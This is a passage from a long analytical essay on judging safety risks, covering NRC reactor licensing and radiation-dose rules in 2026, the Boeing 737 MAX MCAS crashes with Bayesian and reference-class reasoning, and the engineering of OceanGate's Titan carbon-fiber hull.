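Criticality is an early milestone, and Fermi's pile reached it without a cooling system. It lets engineers check their reactivity calculations. But a reactor that has run only briefly at low power contains few fission products, so engineers learn little from its first criticality about how well it can remove decay heat.

The NRC has moved more slowly. In the summer of 2026 it proposed a 553-page revision of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In September its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the whole overhaul would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The NRC therefore missed the November deadline.

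The NRC finished its first major reactor rule under the order on October 22. Companies may now use results from Energy Department or military demonstration reactors when they apply for a commercial license (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data*, 2026). Trump had wanted the NRC to look only at risks new to the commercial version, but under the final rule applicants must still prove that they meet the NRC's requirements and must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

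### Whether licensing is too slow

Delaying a reactor can lead to deaths from the power sources it would have replaced. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, so if the reactor would have replaced coal, each year of delay would lead to about 190 deaths. The number is much lower if it would have replaced gas, and close to zero if it would have replaced wind or solar power. A regulator who counts only the accidents that a long review might prevent leaves these deaths out.

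Some of the delay also added no safety. Contested hearings, in which members of the public can challenge an application, often took years, partly because they began only after the NRC's staff had finished their technical review. Under a rule completed on October 30, hearings will start as soon as the NRC accepts a dispute and run alongside the review. The NRC expects most to finish in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The rule does not change the standards applicants must meet.

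The NRC's share of the blame for the shortage of reactors is harder to determine. According to Order 14300, the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, but only two since then that have entered commercial operation. Those two are Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. Their owners applied in 2008, received a license in 2012, and began selling power in 2023 and 2024. An 18-month review would have saved them about two and a half years out of fifteen or sixteen. Construction took most of the remaining time. Regulators can also delay construction by demanding design changes, and the order tells the NRC to set strict conditions for such demands.

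Critics of the orders are more worried about independence. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in the 1970s, largely because the two jobs conflicted. The pilot program brings them close together again. The energy secretary assigns each reactor a team that includes people with the authority to approve or oppose the application, and under the order the team must help the applicant. Every member reports directly to the secretary, so an engineer who finds a serious fault would have to raise it with a boss who has a public deadline to meet. This makes the approval of the four reactors weaker evidence that they are safe, though it does not mean that any of them is unsafe.

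The NRC has also narrowed the work of its independent advisers. Under a rule it announced on November 12, the advisory committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Experts' time is limited, and the tenth copy of a design probably needs less of it than the first. But familiar parts, such as the relief valve that failed at Three Mile Island, may get less attention than they deserve.

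### Whether low doses cause cancer in proportion

The legal limit for a member of the public is 100 millirems a year from a licensed facility, which equals 1 millisievert (mSv). Suppose that 1,000 people receive that dose every year for 50 years. A common estimate is that each sievert, or 1,000 mSv, adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying from cancer. If harm is proportional to dose, the expected number of deaths is

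1,000 people × 0.001 Sv a year × 50 years × 0.05 per Sv = 2.5

The same formula gives a prediction for other limits in the dispute:

| Dose per year | Standard | Predicted deaths per 1,000 people over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mSv | Current standard for airborne emissions | 0.25 |
| 0.25 mSv | Standard the NRC has proposed | 0.6 |
| 1 mSv | Limit for the public | 2.5 |
| 20 mSv | International recommendation for workers, on average | 50 |
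| 50 mSv | American limit for workers | 125 |

Actual doses are usually far below these limits. The emissions standards, for instance, apply to an imaginary person who lives at the plant's boundary.

No one could find the 2.5 deaths by studying those 1,000 people. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, a figure the NRC cites in its proposed radiation rule of July 2026, so around 200 of the 1,000 would die of them without the exposure. Chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 13. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 20 to 20.25 percent, researchers would need about 400,000 exposed people and as many unexposed ones. Weinberg's 8 billion mice were an extreme case of the same problem. Even with groups that large, a small difference in smoking between the exposed and unexposed people could create or hide an effect of that size.

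Evidence from higher doses is much better. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, the risk of solid cancer rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligrays, which for most of their exposure is about 100 mSv. Below that, chance and small biases hide any effect. The people in the example receive 50 mSv in total, spread over decades, which gives cells time to repair damage. The usual figure of 5 percent per sievert already allows for this by halving the risk seen at high doses. Without that adjustment, the prediction would be 5 deaths. If there is a threshold for harm above 1 mSv a year, the prediction would be zero.

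The largest studies of nuclear workers give some support to the proportional model. One published in 2023 followed about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even among workers whose career total was under 100 milligrays. This is evidence against a threshold near 100 milligrays, but it cannot establish the effect of 1 mSv a year.

Order 14300 states that the proportional model lacks a "sound scientific basis" and leads to irrational results, such as protecting people from doses smaller than natural background radiation. The second complaint is weaker than it sounds, because if the model is right, natural radiation causes some cancers and an extra dose causes a few more, even if it is much smaller than the background. The comparison may still be a good reason not to spend much on preventing such small doses.

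The NRC did not adopt the order's scientific claim. It called the linear model the most appropriate one available and found no scientific consensus on a threshold. It also cited a 2020 analysis concluding that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the nuclear industry, saw no technical reason to change the model or ALARA. The NRC kept the model but proposed to abolish ALARA.

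### What ALARA costs

ALARA has always allowed for cost, because it requires doses to be only as low as is *reasonably* achievable. But the NRC argues that plants often treat it as an order to reduce doses whenever they can. In its proposal, the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable spending limit. A person-rem is a dose of 1 rem, or 10 mSv, to one person. At a 5 percent risk of death per sievert, 2,000 person-rems cause one death, so the limit amounts to $10.4 million per life saved. For the 1,000 people in the example, who receive 5,000 person-rems altogether, it would justify spending up to $26 million to remove the whole dose.

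According to the NRC, the amounts companies are willing to spend vary widely and generally far exceed its own benchmark. If so, they could probably have saved more lives by spending the difference elsewhere. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives a smaller example. A worker in a full protective suit and respirator moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than the radiation, as McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

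Replacing ALARA may not speed up construction much, however. The NRC estimates that its radiation proposals would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. That is about $100,000 for each of the more than ninety power reactors, and less once the share going to hospitals and other users of radioactive material is subtracted. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, such as fewer disputes over new designs. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the NRC's statement, in the same proposal, that competition in AI and a national energy emergency "demand urgent action".

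Under the proposal, plants would take set precautions as doses rise, such as training workers above 1 mSv a year and monitoring them individually above 5 mSv. Higley points out that removing ALARA would weaken an argument for the NRC's 50 mSv limit for workers, at the top of that scale. The NRC once declined to lower that limit to the international 20 mSv because workers' actual doses were already lower, partly because of ALARA. The industry replies that it has its own reasons to keep doses down, since work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. The proposed rule could take effect in early 2027, according to ASNT, the American Society for Nondestructive Testing.

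Zhang reports that the Department of Energy stopped using ALARA in 2025 without a public rulemaking. The NRC, by contrast, published its reasoning and cost estimates and asked for comments, so outsiders could check them and object before anything changed.

### Whether a sodium-cooled reactor can lose its cooling

None of this determines whether a particular reactor can overheat. The first large test of the new licensing pace was a reactor that TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, plans to run at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC accepted TerraPower's application in May 2024. Its staff finished their safety evaluation in December 2025, and the NRC issued a construction permit in March 2026.

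The reactor would produce 840 megawatts of heat and use liquid sodium as its coolant. In most American reactors the water is under about 150 times atmospheric pressure, so it flashes into steam when a pipe breaks. Sodium leaves the core at around 500 °C and does not boil until about 880 °C, so it can stay liquid at close to ordinary pressure. Reviewers of such a design still have to consider what happens if the vessel leaks. The core sits in a deep pool of sodium, and a second vessel around the first would catch a leak before the sodium level fell below the fuel.

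The reactor must also remove decay heat if the power fails. An hour after shutdown, that heat is about 1 percent of full power, or 9 megawatts, and after a day about 4 megawatts. At Kemmerer, air would rise past the outside of the vessel and carry the heat away without pumps, electricity or an operator's decision. That would avoid many of the failures that dominated the Reactor Safety Study. Engineers still have to prove that enough air flows in every condition, including when something blocks a duct.

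A harder problem is what happens to the chain reaction if the pumps stop and the control rods fail to go in. In April 1986, three weeks before Chernobyl, engineers in Idaho tested this on a small sodium-cooled reactor called EBR-II. They cut the pumps at full power with the automatic shutdown disabled. The core heated up and expanded, so more neutrons escaped and the power fell by itself, with no damage to the fuel. The test gave unusually direct evidence that the reactor could safely withstand this kind of failure.

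But EBR-II produced only 62.5 megawatts of heat, about a thirteenth of the Kemmerer reactor's output, and boiling sodium affects large cores differently from small ones. When sodium boils away, neutrons move faster and produce more new neutrons per fission, which raises reactivity, but more of them also leak out of the core, which lowers it. Leakage is weaker in a large core, so boiling near the center can raise the power. TerraPower therefore has to show by analysis that its core would not get hot enough to boil the sodium, or that other feedbacks would outweigh this effect. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, considers this kind of instability a major flaw of sodium-cooled reactors.

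Sodium also burns in air and reacts violently with water. A sodium leak started a fire at Japan's Monju reactor in 1995. TerraPower's design keeps the sodium away from the steam equipment by passing the reactor's heat to molten salt instead of directly to water. But engineers must then study how sodium reacts with the salt.

Instead of a containment building like the one at Three Mile Island, TerraPower proposes a "functional containment", in which the fuel, the sodium, the vessels and other barriers together limit any release. The reactor's low pressure makes this plausible, because there would be no burst of steam to hold in. The NRC's staff found no safety reason to refuse a construction permit, but they did not reach a final conclusion on whether the functional containment was adequate, because the design and its analysis were still preliminary.

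Postponing such questions is normal under the NRC's two-step process, since the plant needs a separate license before it can operate. Lyman objected that adding a conventional containment would be impractical once construction was under way. The order calls for strict limits on design changes during construction, which would make a late correction even harder.

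## The Boeing 737 MAX and the safety record of aviation

Airliners provide far more data on accident rates than nuclear reactors, whose accidents are so rare that half a century of operation barely tests an estimate of their frequency. Airliners made about 33 million flights in 2025, and according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the rate of fatal accidents was 60 percent lower in the last decade than in the decade before. In 2019, large passenger planes had one fatal accident per 5.58 million flights, or 0.18 per million, according to a Dutch consulting firm cited in Claims Journal (2020).

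One of the eight fatal accidents in 2019 was the second crash in five months of a new airliner, the Boeing 737 MAX. Deaths in crashes of large commercial planes still fell by more than half that year. The industry's record was a good reason to board a jet one knew nothing about, but it was a poor guide to the safety of the MAX, which had a fault that other airliners did not share.

Much of the evidence about that fault comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That objection gives some reason to doubt the committee's judgments of motive, but less reason to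 doubt the technical history, which relies on Boeing's emails and test records and on the official accident reports.

### How MCAS worked

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certified the MAX in March 2017 as the latest version of a plane from 1967. Its larger new engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. If this angle grows too large, the plane stalls and loses lift.

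MCAS did this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In the original design it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airline passengers almost never experience. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per command. The stabilizer could travel only about 5 degrees in that direction, so two uncorrected commands would move it nearly to its limit.

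The MAX had an angle sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would start again a few seconds after they stopped. To end the cycle, they had to cut the power to the stabilizer's motor with two other switches and then turn a wheel by hand.

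For the Air Force's KC-46 tanker, Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards than the MAX's. It took readings from two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the controls. Boeing built both aircraft after the same century of aviation progress, so knowing that history would not tell anyone which MCAS was safer.

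### The four-second assumption

Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS might activate by mistake. They assumed that pilots would recognize this as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they had trained for, and deal with it within four seconds, the time assumed in FAA guidance. Boeing therefore did not rate the failure as hazardous enough to require a second sensor.

The assumption that pilots would react quickly had little evidence behind it. An international panel of regulators found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times, and noted that pilots in past accidents had often taken much longer. Boeing also hadn't tested what else a false angle-of-attack reading would do in the cockpit. A false reading sets off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and also makes the airspeed and altitude readings wrong, so the crew must sort out several apparent emergencies at once.

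In November 2012, Boeing tested how two of its pilots responded to a runaway stabilizer in a simulator. One recovered in about four seconds; the other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no sign that the company told the FAA.

In December 2015 an engineer asked whether a single bad sensor could make MCAS malfunction. When the subject came up again in June 2016, a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately if the readings were faulty. That month a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his corrections. Another engineer did not think this was a safety problem, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". A review meeting decided against a redesign. Boeing had also finished its analysis of single and combined failures before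 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and did not repeat it afterwards.

Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and in March 2016 it got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that Boeing had redesigned the system. Airline pilots had never heard of MCAS, so they could hardly prepare for it.

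### The crashes of October 2018 and March 2019

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down until a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to use the cutoff switches. They landed safely, but the captain mentioned neither the stabilizer nor the switches in the maintenance log. The next morning another crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

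On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in six minutes. According to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report, the crew used the cutoff switches but could not move the stabilizer by hand, and its motor was running again shortly before the final dive. All 157 people on board died.

The Indonesian accident report concluded that relying on one sensor had left the flight controls exposed to a single failure. It also found problems at the airline. A mechanic had offered photographs as proof of the sensor's installation, but investigators rejected them because they showed a different plane. Better maintenance might have prevented the first crash, but a design in which one bad part can force an airliner into a dive depends on perfect maintenance at every airline.

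### The forecast of 15 more crashes

On December 3, 2018, five weeks after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, there would be 15.4 fatal accidents and more than 2,900 deaths. They assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 planes and that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly within 10 seconds (AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019)). The House committee gives the period as 30 years. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 45 years, and quotes the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer.

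The FAA let the MAX keep flying. It had already ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer, without mentioning MCAS, and it expected a software fix by July 2019. According to FlightGlobal, Steve Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, said the agency's analysis was meant to help determine how quickly Boeing had to fix the software. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's.

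Converting the forecast to a rate helps that defense make more sense. Boeing's figures imply that each MAX made about three flights a day in early 2019. At that pace, 4,800 planes would make roughly 160 million flights in 30 years, so 15.4 crashes is about 0.1 per million flights. Between December and July, some 400 planes would make about 250,000 flights. The expected number of crashes before the fix was therefore 0.025, or about a 1 in 40 chance of a crash.

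People can disagree about whether a 1 in 40 chance of losing an airliner was worth taking to avoid grounding the fleet. But the figure itself depended on the crews. If the number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews who fail, the same method gives:

| Crews who fail | Crashes per million flights | Expected crashes before July 2019 | Crashes over the fleet's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 15 |
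| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 150 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 1.2 | 770 |

In December 2018 the FAA knew of two crews who had faced the fault. One had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot's help. In Boeing's simulator, one pilot in two had failed. The FAA's reminder to pilots may have improved their chances, but none of this experience supported the assumption that they would handle the fault 99 times in 100. The committee also thought that assumption far too optimistic.

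Even after the second crash, the FAA said that its review of the fleet's performance showed "no systemic performance issues". Regulators in China, Britain, Germany and elsewhere had already grounded the plane. The FAA grounded it on March 13, after new satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents.

### How much two crashes prove

Someone who knew nothing about MCAS could still have used Bayes' rule to learn from the crashes. The rule multiplies the odds that a plane is defective by the probability of the evidence if the plane is defective, divided by the probability of the evidence if it is not.

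Suppose an ordinary type of airliner has 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights and a defective type has 4. Suppose also that 1 new type in 100 is defective, so the odds that a new type is defective start at 1 to 99. Over 200,000 flights, the expected number of fatal accidents is 0.04 for an ordinary type and 0.8 for a defective one. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−expected number), which is 3.9 percent for the ordinary type and 55 percent for the defective one. That is 14 times as likely for the defective type, so after a fatal accident the odds that the type is defective are 14 to 99, a probability of about 12 percent.

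The probability of another crash within the next 300,000 flights is 5.8 percent under one hypothesis and 70 percent under the other, a ratio of 12. If that crash happened, the odds would rise to about 168 to 99, a probability of 63 percent.

The actual numbers of flights were smaller. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2019) gives the MAX one fatal loss at a rate of 4.90 per million flights, which implies about 204,000 flights by the end of 2018. The 2021 edition gives two losses at 7.12 per million, or about 281,000 flights, nearly all before the grounding. The second crash therefore came within the next 77,000 flights, which is stronger evidence of a defect than a second crash within 300,000 flights would be.

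| Flights before and after the end of the first period | Evidence in each period | Chance of a defect after one crash | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 and 300,000 (invented) | At least one crash | 12% | 63% |
| 204,000 and 77,000 (from Boeing's rates) | At least one crash | 12% | 71% |
| 204,000 and 77,000 (from Boeing's rates) | Exactly one crash | 9% | 58% |

The last row is the most accurate because it also accounts for the fact that no other MAX crashed in either period. Another advantage is that, with exact counts, the result after two crashes depends only on the total number of flights, not on where one divides them.

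These percentages are uncertain. KING 5, a Seattle television station, counted 650,000 flights before the second crash, which would reduce the 58 percent to about 25 percent. The assumed share of new types that are defective matters even more. Two crashes in 281,000 flights raise the chance that the MAX is defective to 12 percent if that share is 1 in 1,000, and to 88 percent if it is 1 in 20.

However, a regulator does not need to be sure of a defect before acting. After a single crash, with a 12 percent chance that the plane is defective, the expected accident rate is 0.12 × 4 + 0.88 × 0.2, or about 0.66 per million flights, which is more than three times the normal rate.

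A short record without accidents is much weaker evidence. The day after the Ethiopian crash, AirInsight, an aviation website, tried to calm nervous flyers by pointing out that the MAX had made 19,017 flights in the United States from January through November 2018 without any "events". But a type with 4 fatal accidents per million flights would get through that many flights safely 93 percent of the time, and an ordinary type 99.6 percent of the time. These probabilities are so close that the American record would lower a 12 percent chance of a defect only to 11.3 percent. A type would have to make about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below 0.2 per million.

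### What the design revealed before any crash

An engineer reading the design in 2016 could have learned about as much from it as from the later crashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all dangerous airliner types have a system that can repeatedly force the nose down because of one bad sensor, while only 1 in 200 ordinary types has one. Finding such a system would multiply the odds that a type is dangerous by 100, raising a 1 percent chance to about 50 percent. The two crashes multiplied the odds by about 138.

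The engineer could also have asked how often the sensors fail. They stick out of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment hit them, and CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. The engineer would then have needed to find out what a crew would do, and Boeing had some evidence on that from its simulator.

This is easier to see in hindsight. An airliner has thousands of features that might matter, and Boeing's engineers had a plausible reason to think MCAS was harmless. The FAA was in a worse position to notice the problem. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, and different FAA offices received different pieces of information about MCAS. None of the 88 papers written during certification on particular issues with the plane was specifically about MCAS. Reading the design works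 only if someone who can see all of it also checks the assumptions.

### Choosing the reference class

The Bayesian example took 0.2 accidents per million flights as normal, but that figure depends on which planes one counts. Boeing's 2019 edition offers several candidates:

| Reference class | Fatal losses per million flights, up to 2018 |
|---|---|
| All commercial jets since 1959 | 0.64 |
| 737-100 and -200, the original models | 0.91 |
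| 737-300 to -500 | 0.25 |
| 737-600 to -900, the generation before the MAX | 0.08 |
| Jets with a repeating nose-down system that depends on one sensor | No earlier record |

The MAX is a jet and a 737, and it had a flight control that relied on a single sensor. It was legally a 737 because the FAA certified it by amending an existing certificate. These descriptions are all true, but they lead to very different expectations about its safety. People could also count the first crash as a Lion Air accident, and the European Union had banned that airline from its airports from 2007 to 2016. In February 2019, FAA officials told DeFazio that the accident was a "one-off".

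Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it affects every major account of probability. It is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency, since they must specify the group in which the frequency is measured. But people who treat probability as a degree of belief also need a reason to start from 0.08 instead of 0.91. Hájek's response was to treat conditional probability as basic. On that view, the plane has one probability of crashing given that it is a 737 and another given that it has a single-sensor control, but no probability of crashing apart from such conditions.

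Some reference classes are more useful than others. The cases in a narrow class resemble the new case most closely, but there are few of them, and the class that mattered most for the MAX had none. A wide class has plenty of data but may leave out the feature that decides the outcome. This happens when a submersible operator relies on the safety record of certified vessels, or when someone treats "technology" as the reference class for an AI system.

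### The outside view and its critics

Psychologists have a good argument for using base rates anyway. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo explained it with the story of a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. After the forecasts, Kahneman had asked an expert on the team how similar groups had done. About 40 percent had never finished, and the others had taken at least seven years. The expert had known this but had not used it in his own forecast.

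Kahneman and Lovallo called the first kind of forecast the inside view, because the forecaster starts from the details of the case and imagines how events will unfold. The outside view starts from the results of similar cases. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed it into a method called reference class forecasting. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the actual costs of 258 transport projects with their budgets. Almost nine in ten had cost more than planned, and rail projects had gone over by 45 percent on average. A planner who adds 45 percent to a railway's budget without studying its route will often predict the cost more accurately than one who has studied the route in detail.

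Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepted this for cases like student projects, where the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble one another. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he objected to extending it to cases that are less alike. He argued that when the causes differ, each side can choose a reference class that favors its conclusion and then refuse to discuss details on the grounds that they belong to the inside view.

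Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a compromise in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). He suggested that forecasters use several reference classes and causal models, weight each by how well it fits, and adjust the result for what they know about the case. This avoids having to pick a single class, although the weights are still a matter of judgment.

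Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people had stretched the term "outside view" to cover analogies, trend lines, deference to experts and much else. He said they then credited all of these with the good results that researchers had found for reference class forecasting. He recommended naming the specific method, which would make it easier to see how much evidence supports it.

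The MAX supports both sides. Yudkowsky's condition was not met, because the single-sensor control set the plane apart from the airliners in the record. But Boeing's engineers reasoned about the mechanism in detail and still reached the wrong answer, partly because they assumed a pilot would recognize the fault and reach for the right switches in four seconds. Data on how long pilots had taken to respond in real emergencies would have been a better guide. The hazard analysis should have included this outside view of one step in the accident.

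### When the record should decide

A base rate should carry the most weight when there are many past cases, the same kinds of causes produced them, and nothing known about the new case sets it apart. This is true for a passenger boarding an unfamiliar airliner, and for a manager estimating when a project will finish, because detailed forecasts of project completion have a poor record.

Knowledge of the mechanism should count for more than the past record when it reveals a feature that affects the outcome and that the past cases lacked, or when the record is too short for the risk in question. A few hundred thousand flights cannot show that a plane meets a standard of one fatal accident in several million flights. A design change also makes the earlier record and analysis less useful, because they describe a different machine. Boeing's failure analysis lost much of its value in March 2016,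 when the limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The repaired MAX is a useful test of these rules. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading, and the FAA cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020. At that point, almost all the evidence that it was safer came from its design and from tests. By the end of 2025, the MAX had a lifetime rate of 0.27 fatal losses per million flights. That rate isn't accurate for either version, because it combines two crashes in about 281,000 flights before the repair with none in the roughly 7 million after it. At the old rate, there would have been about 50 crashes in those 7 million flights.

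Seven million flights are still too few to show that the MAX is as safe as the previous 737s, which would have had about 0.6 fatal losses over the same number of flights. They also cannot rule out a different fault. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX over Oregon because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place, though no one was killed.

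## The Titan submersible and the argument from innovation

OceanGate, a small company in Everett, Washington, carried paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. No government or independent agency had certified Titan, whereas Boeing had to submit the 737 MAX to a regulator. On June 18, 2023, Titan imploded about 3,350 meters down, killing all five people aboard: Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, who was piloting; an expert on the Titanic; and three paying passengers.

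Rush had argued for years that certification holds back innovation. He may have been right in general, and if so, that would be a reason to change the rules. OceanGate had a good deal of evidence on the separate question of whether a carbon-fiber wall five inches thick could survive repeated trips to the Titanic.

### OceanGate's case against certification

Owners of commercial vessels usually have them "classed", which means that an independent society, such as the American Bureau of Shipping or DNV, reviews the plans, witnesses the critical tests and inspects the vessel at intervals. In February 2019 OceanGate published *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* on its website to explain why it had not done this. The company argued that innovation by definition falls outside any accepted system, and that agencies could take years to approve a design for which no standard existed. It called having to educate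 outsiders about every new idea before testing it "anathema to rapid innovation".

OceanGate also argued that classing missed the main danger, because most accidents at sea and in the air come from operator error, not mechanical failure. It offered sensors that would check the hull on every dive instead, and pointed out that classed submersibles had to validate their depth only every three years.

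Rush made the argument more bluntly in *A Deep Dive Into the Plans to Take Tourists to the ‘Titanic’* (Perrottet, 2019). He said that nobody had been injured in a commercial submersible in over 35 years and that the industry was "obscenely safe, because they have all these regulations." He blamed the same regulations for the industry's failure to innovate or grow.

### A safety record from other vessels

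Rush himself said that the rules had produced the industry's safety record, so that record is poor evidence about a vessel built outside the rules. Members of a Marine Technology Society committee had made a similar point to him in a March 2018 letter, in which they credited the record partly to the industry's adherence to safety standards (Marine Technology Society, 2018).

The record also came from different machines. American guidance limited tourist submersibles to about 45 meters, where the water pressure is about 1/85 of that at the Titanic. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), only nine other active submersibles could dive to 4,000 meters. All nine had metal hulls and met the rules of a classification society or a military standard. As with the MAX's single-sensor control, there were no cases in the most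 relevant reference class.

OceanGate's point about operator error has a similar flaw. Mechanical failures are rare among certified submersibles partly because certifiers look for them, so their rarity doesn't show that mechanical checks are unimportant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that certified submersibles have nine accidents from operator error and one from mechanical failure in every million dives. If skipping the checks made mechanical failures a thousand times as common, there would be 1,000 accidents from mechanical failure and still nine from operator error.

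### How a carbon-fiber cylinder carries pressure

OceanGate recorded the depth of the Titanic as 3,840 meters. The pressure of the water above is its density times gravity times depth:

1,025 kg/m³ × 9.81 m/s² × 3,840 m = 38.6 million pascals

That is about 380 atmospheres, or 5,600 pounds per square inch. The air inside Titan stayed at one atmosphere, so the hull had to withstand nearly all of that pressure.

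Titan's passengers sat in a cylinder about 1.42 meters across on the inside and 1.68 meters on the outside, with a titanium dome at each end. Imagine slicing the cylinder in half lengthwise. The water pushes the halves together, and only the two cut edges, each 0.127 meters thick, resist. The average compression around the circumference is therefore

38.6 × 1.68 ÷ (2 × 0.127) = 255 megapascals

The water also pushes on each dome with a force equal to the weight of about 8,700 metric tons, which puts the cylinder under a compressive stress of about 138 megapascals along its length. The stress around the cylinder is nearly twice that, so OceanGate wound two plies of fiber around the hull for every one that ran lengthwise.

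In a sphere of the same radius and thickness, the compression would be about 138 megapascals in every direction. Most deep submersibles are spheres for this reason. Rush wanted a cylinder because it held more people, and carbon fiber because it was light. He told DW, the German broadcaster, that Titan weighed a little over ten tons, compared with about 25 for existing submersibles. A lighter vessel could use smaller and cheaper support ships.

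Carbon fiber is very strong along the fibers, but only resin holds its layers together. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Boeing studied a similar hull for OceanGate in 2013 and concluded that the strength between layers was roughly a hundredth of the strength along the fibers. This matters little in a perfectly round hull with straight fibers, because most of the load runs along the fibers. But a wrinkle bends the fibers, so compression pushes the layers apart, and a void leaves less resin to hold them together. Engineers call the separation of layers delamination.

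A delaminated wall can still carry a great deal of direct compression, but it bends more easily, and a wall that bends inward can buckle. Resistance to bending rises with the cube of thickness. Titan's final hull had five layers, each about an inch thick. Bonded together, they have a relative stiffness of 5³, or 125. If the innermost layer comes loose, the stiffness falls to 1³ + 4³, or 65. If the wall also splits between the third and fourth layers, the stiffness falls to 1³ + 2³ + 2³, or 17, about 14 percent of the original. These figures assume that the layers separate everywhere and slide freely, so they exaggerate the effect of a partial delamination.

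Each dive squeezes the hull and then releases it, so a flaw too small to cause failure on the first dive can grow a little each time. Engineers find a hull's cycle life, the number of dives it can survive, by loading test pieces repeatedly until they break. OceanGate's original goal was 10,000 dives.

### The scale models and the first hull

Before building each version of the hull, OceanGate tested models at one-third scale. The depths below are approximate.

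| Test | Result | Depth reached | Calculated implosion depth of the full-size cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | A carbon-fiber dome failed | 3,000 m | 13,200 m |
| February 2016 | The model imploded, probably at a dome | 4,200 m | 13,200 m |
| March 2016 | A carbon-fiber dome imploded | 2,800 m | 13,200 m |
| July 2016 | The model imploded | 4,300 m | 13,200 m |
| July 2020 | The model imploded, probably because of wrinkles | 2,800 m | 7,500 m |
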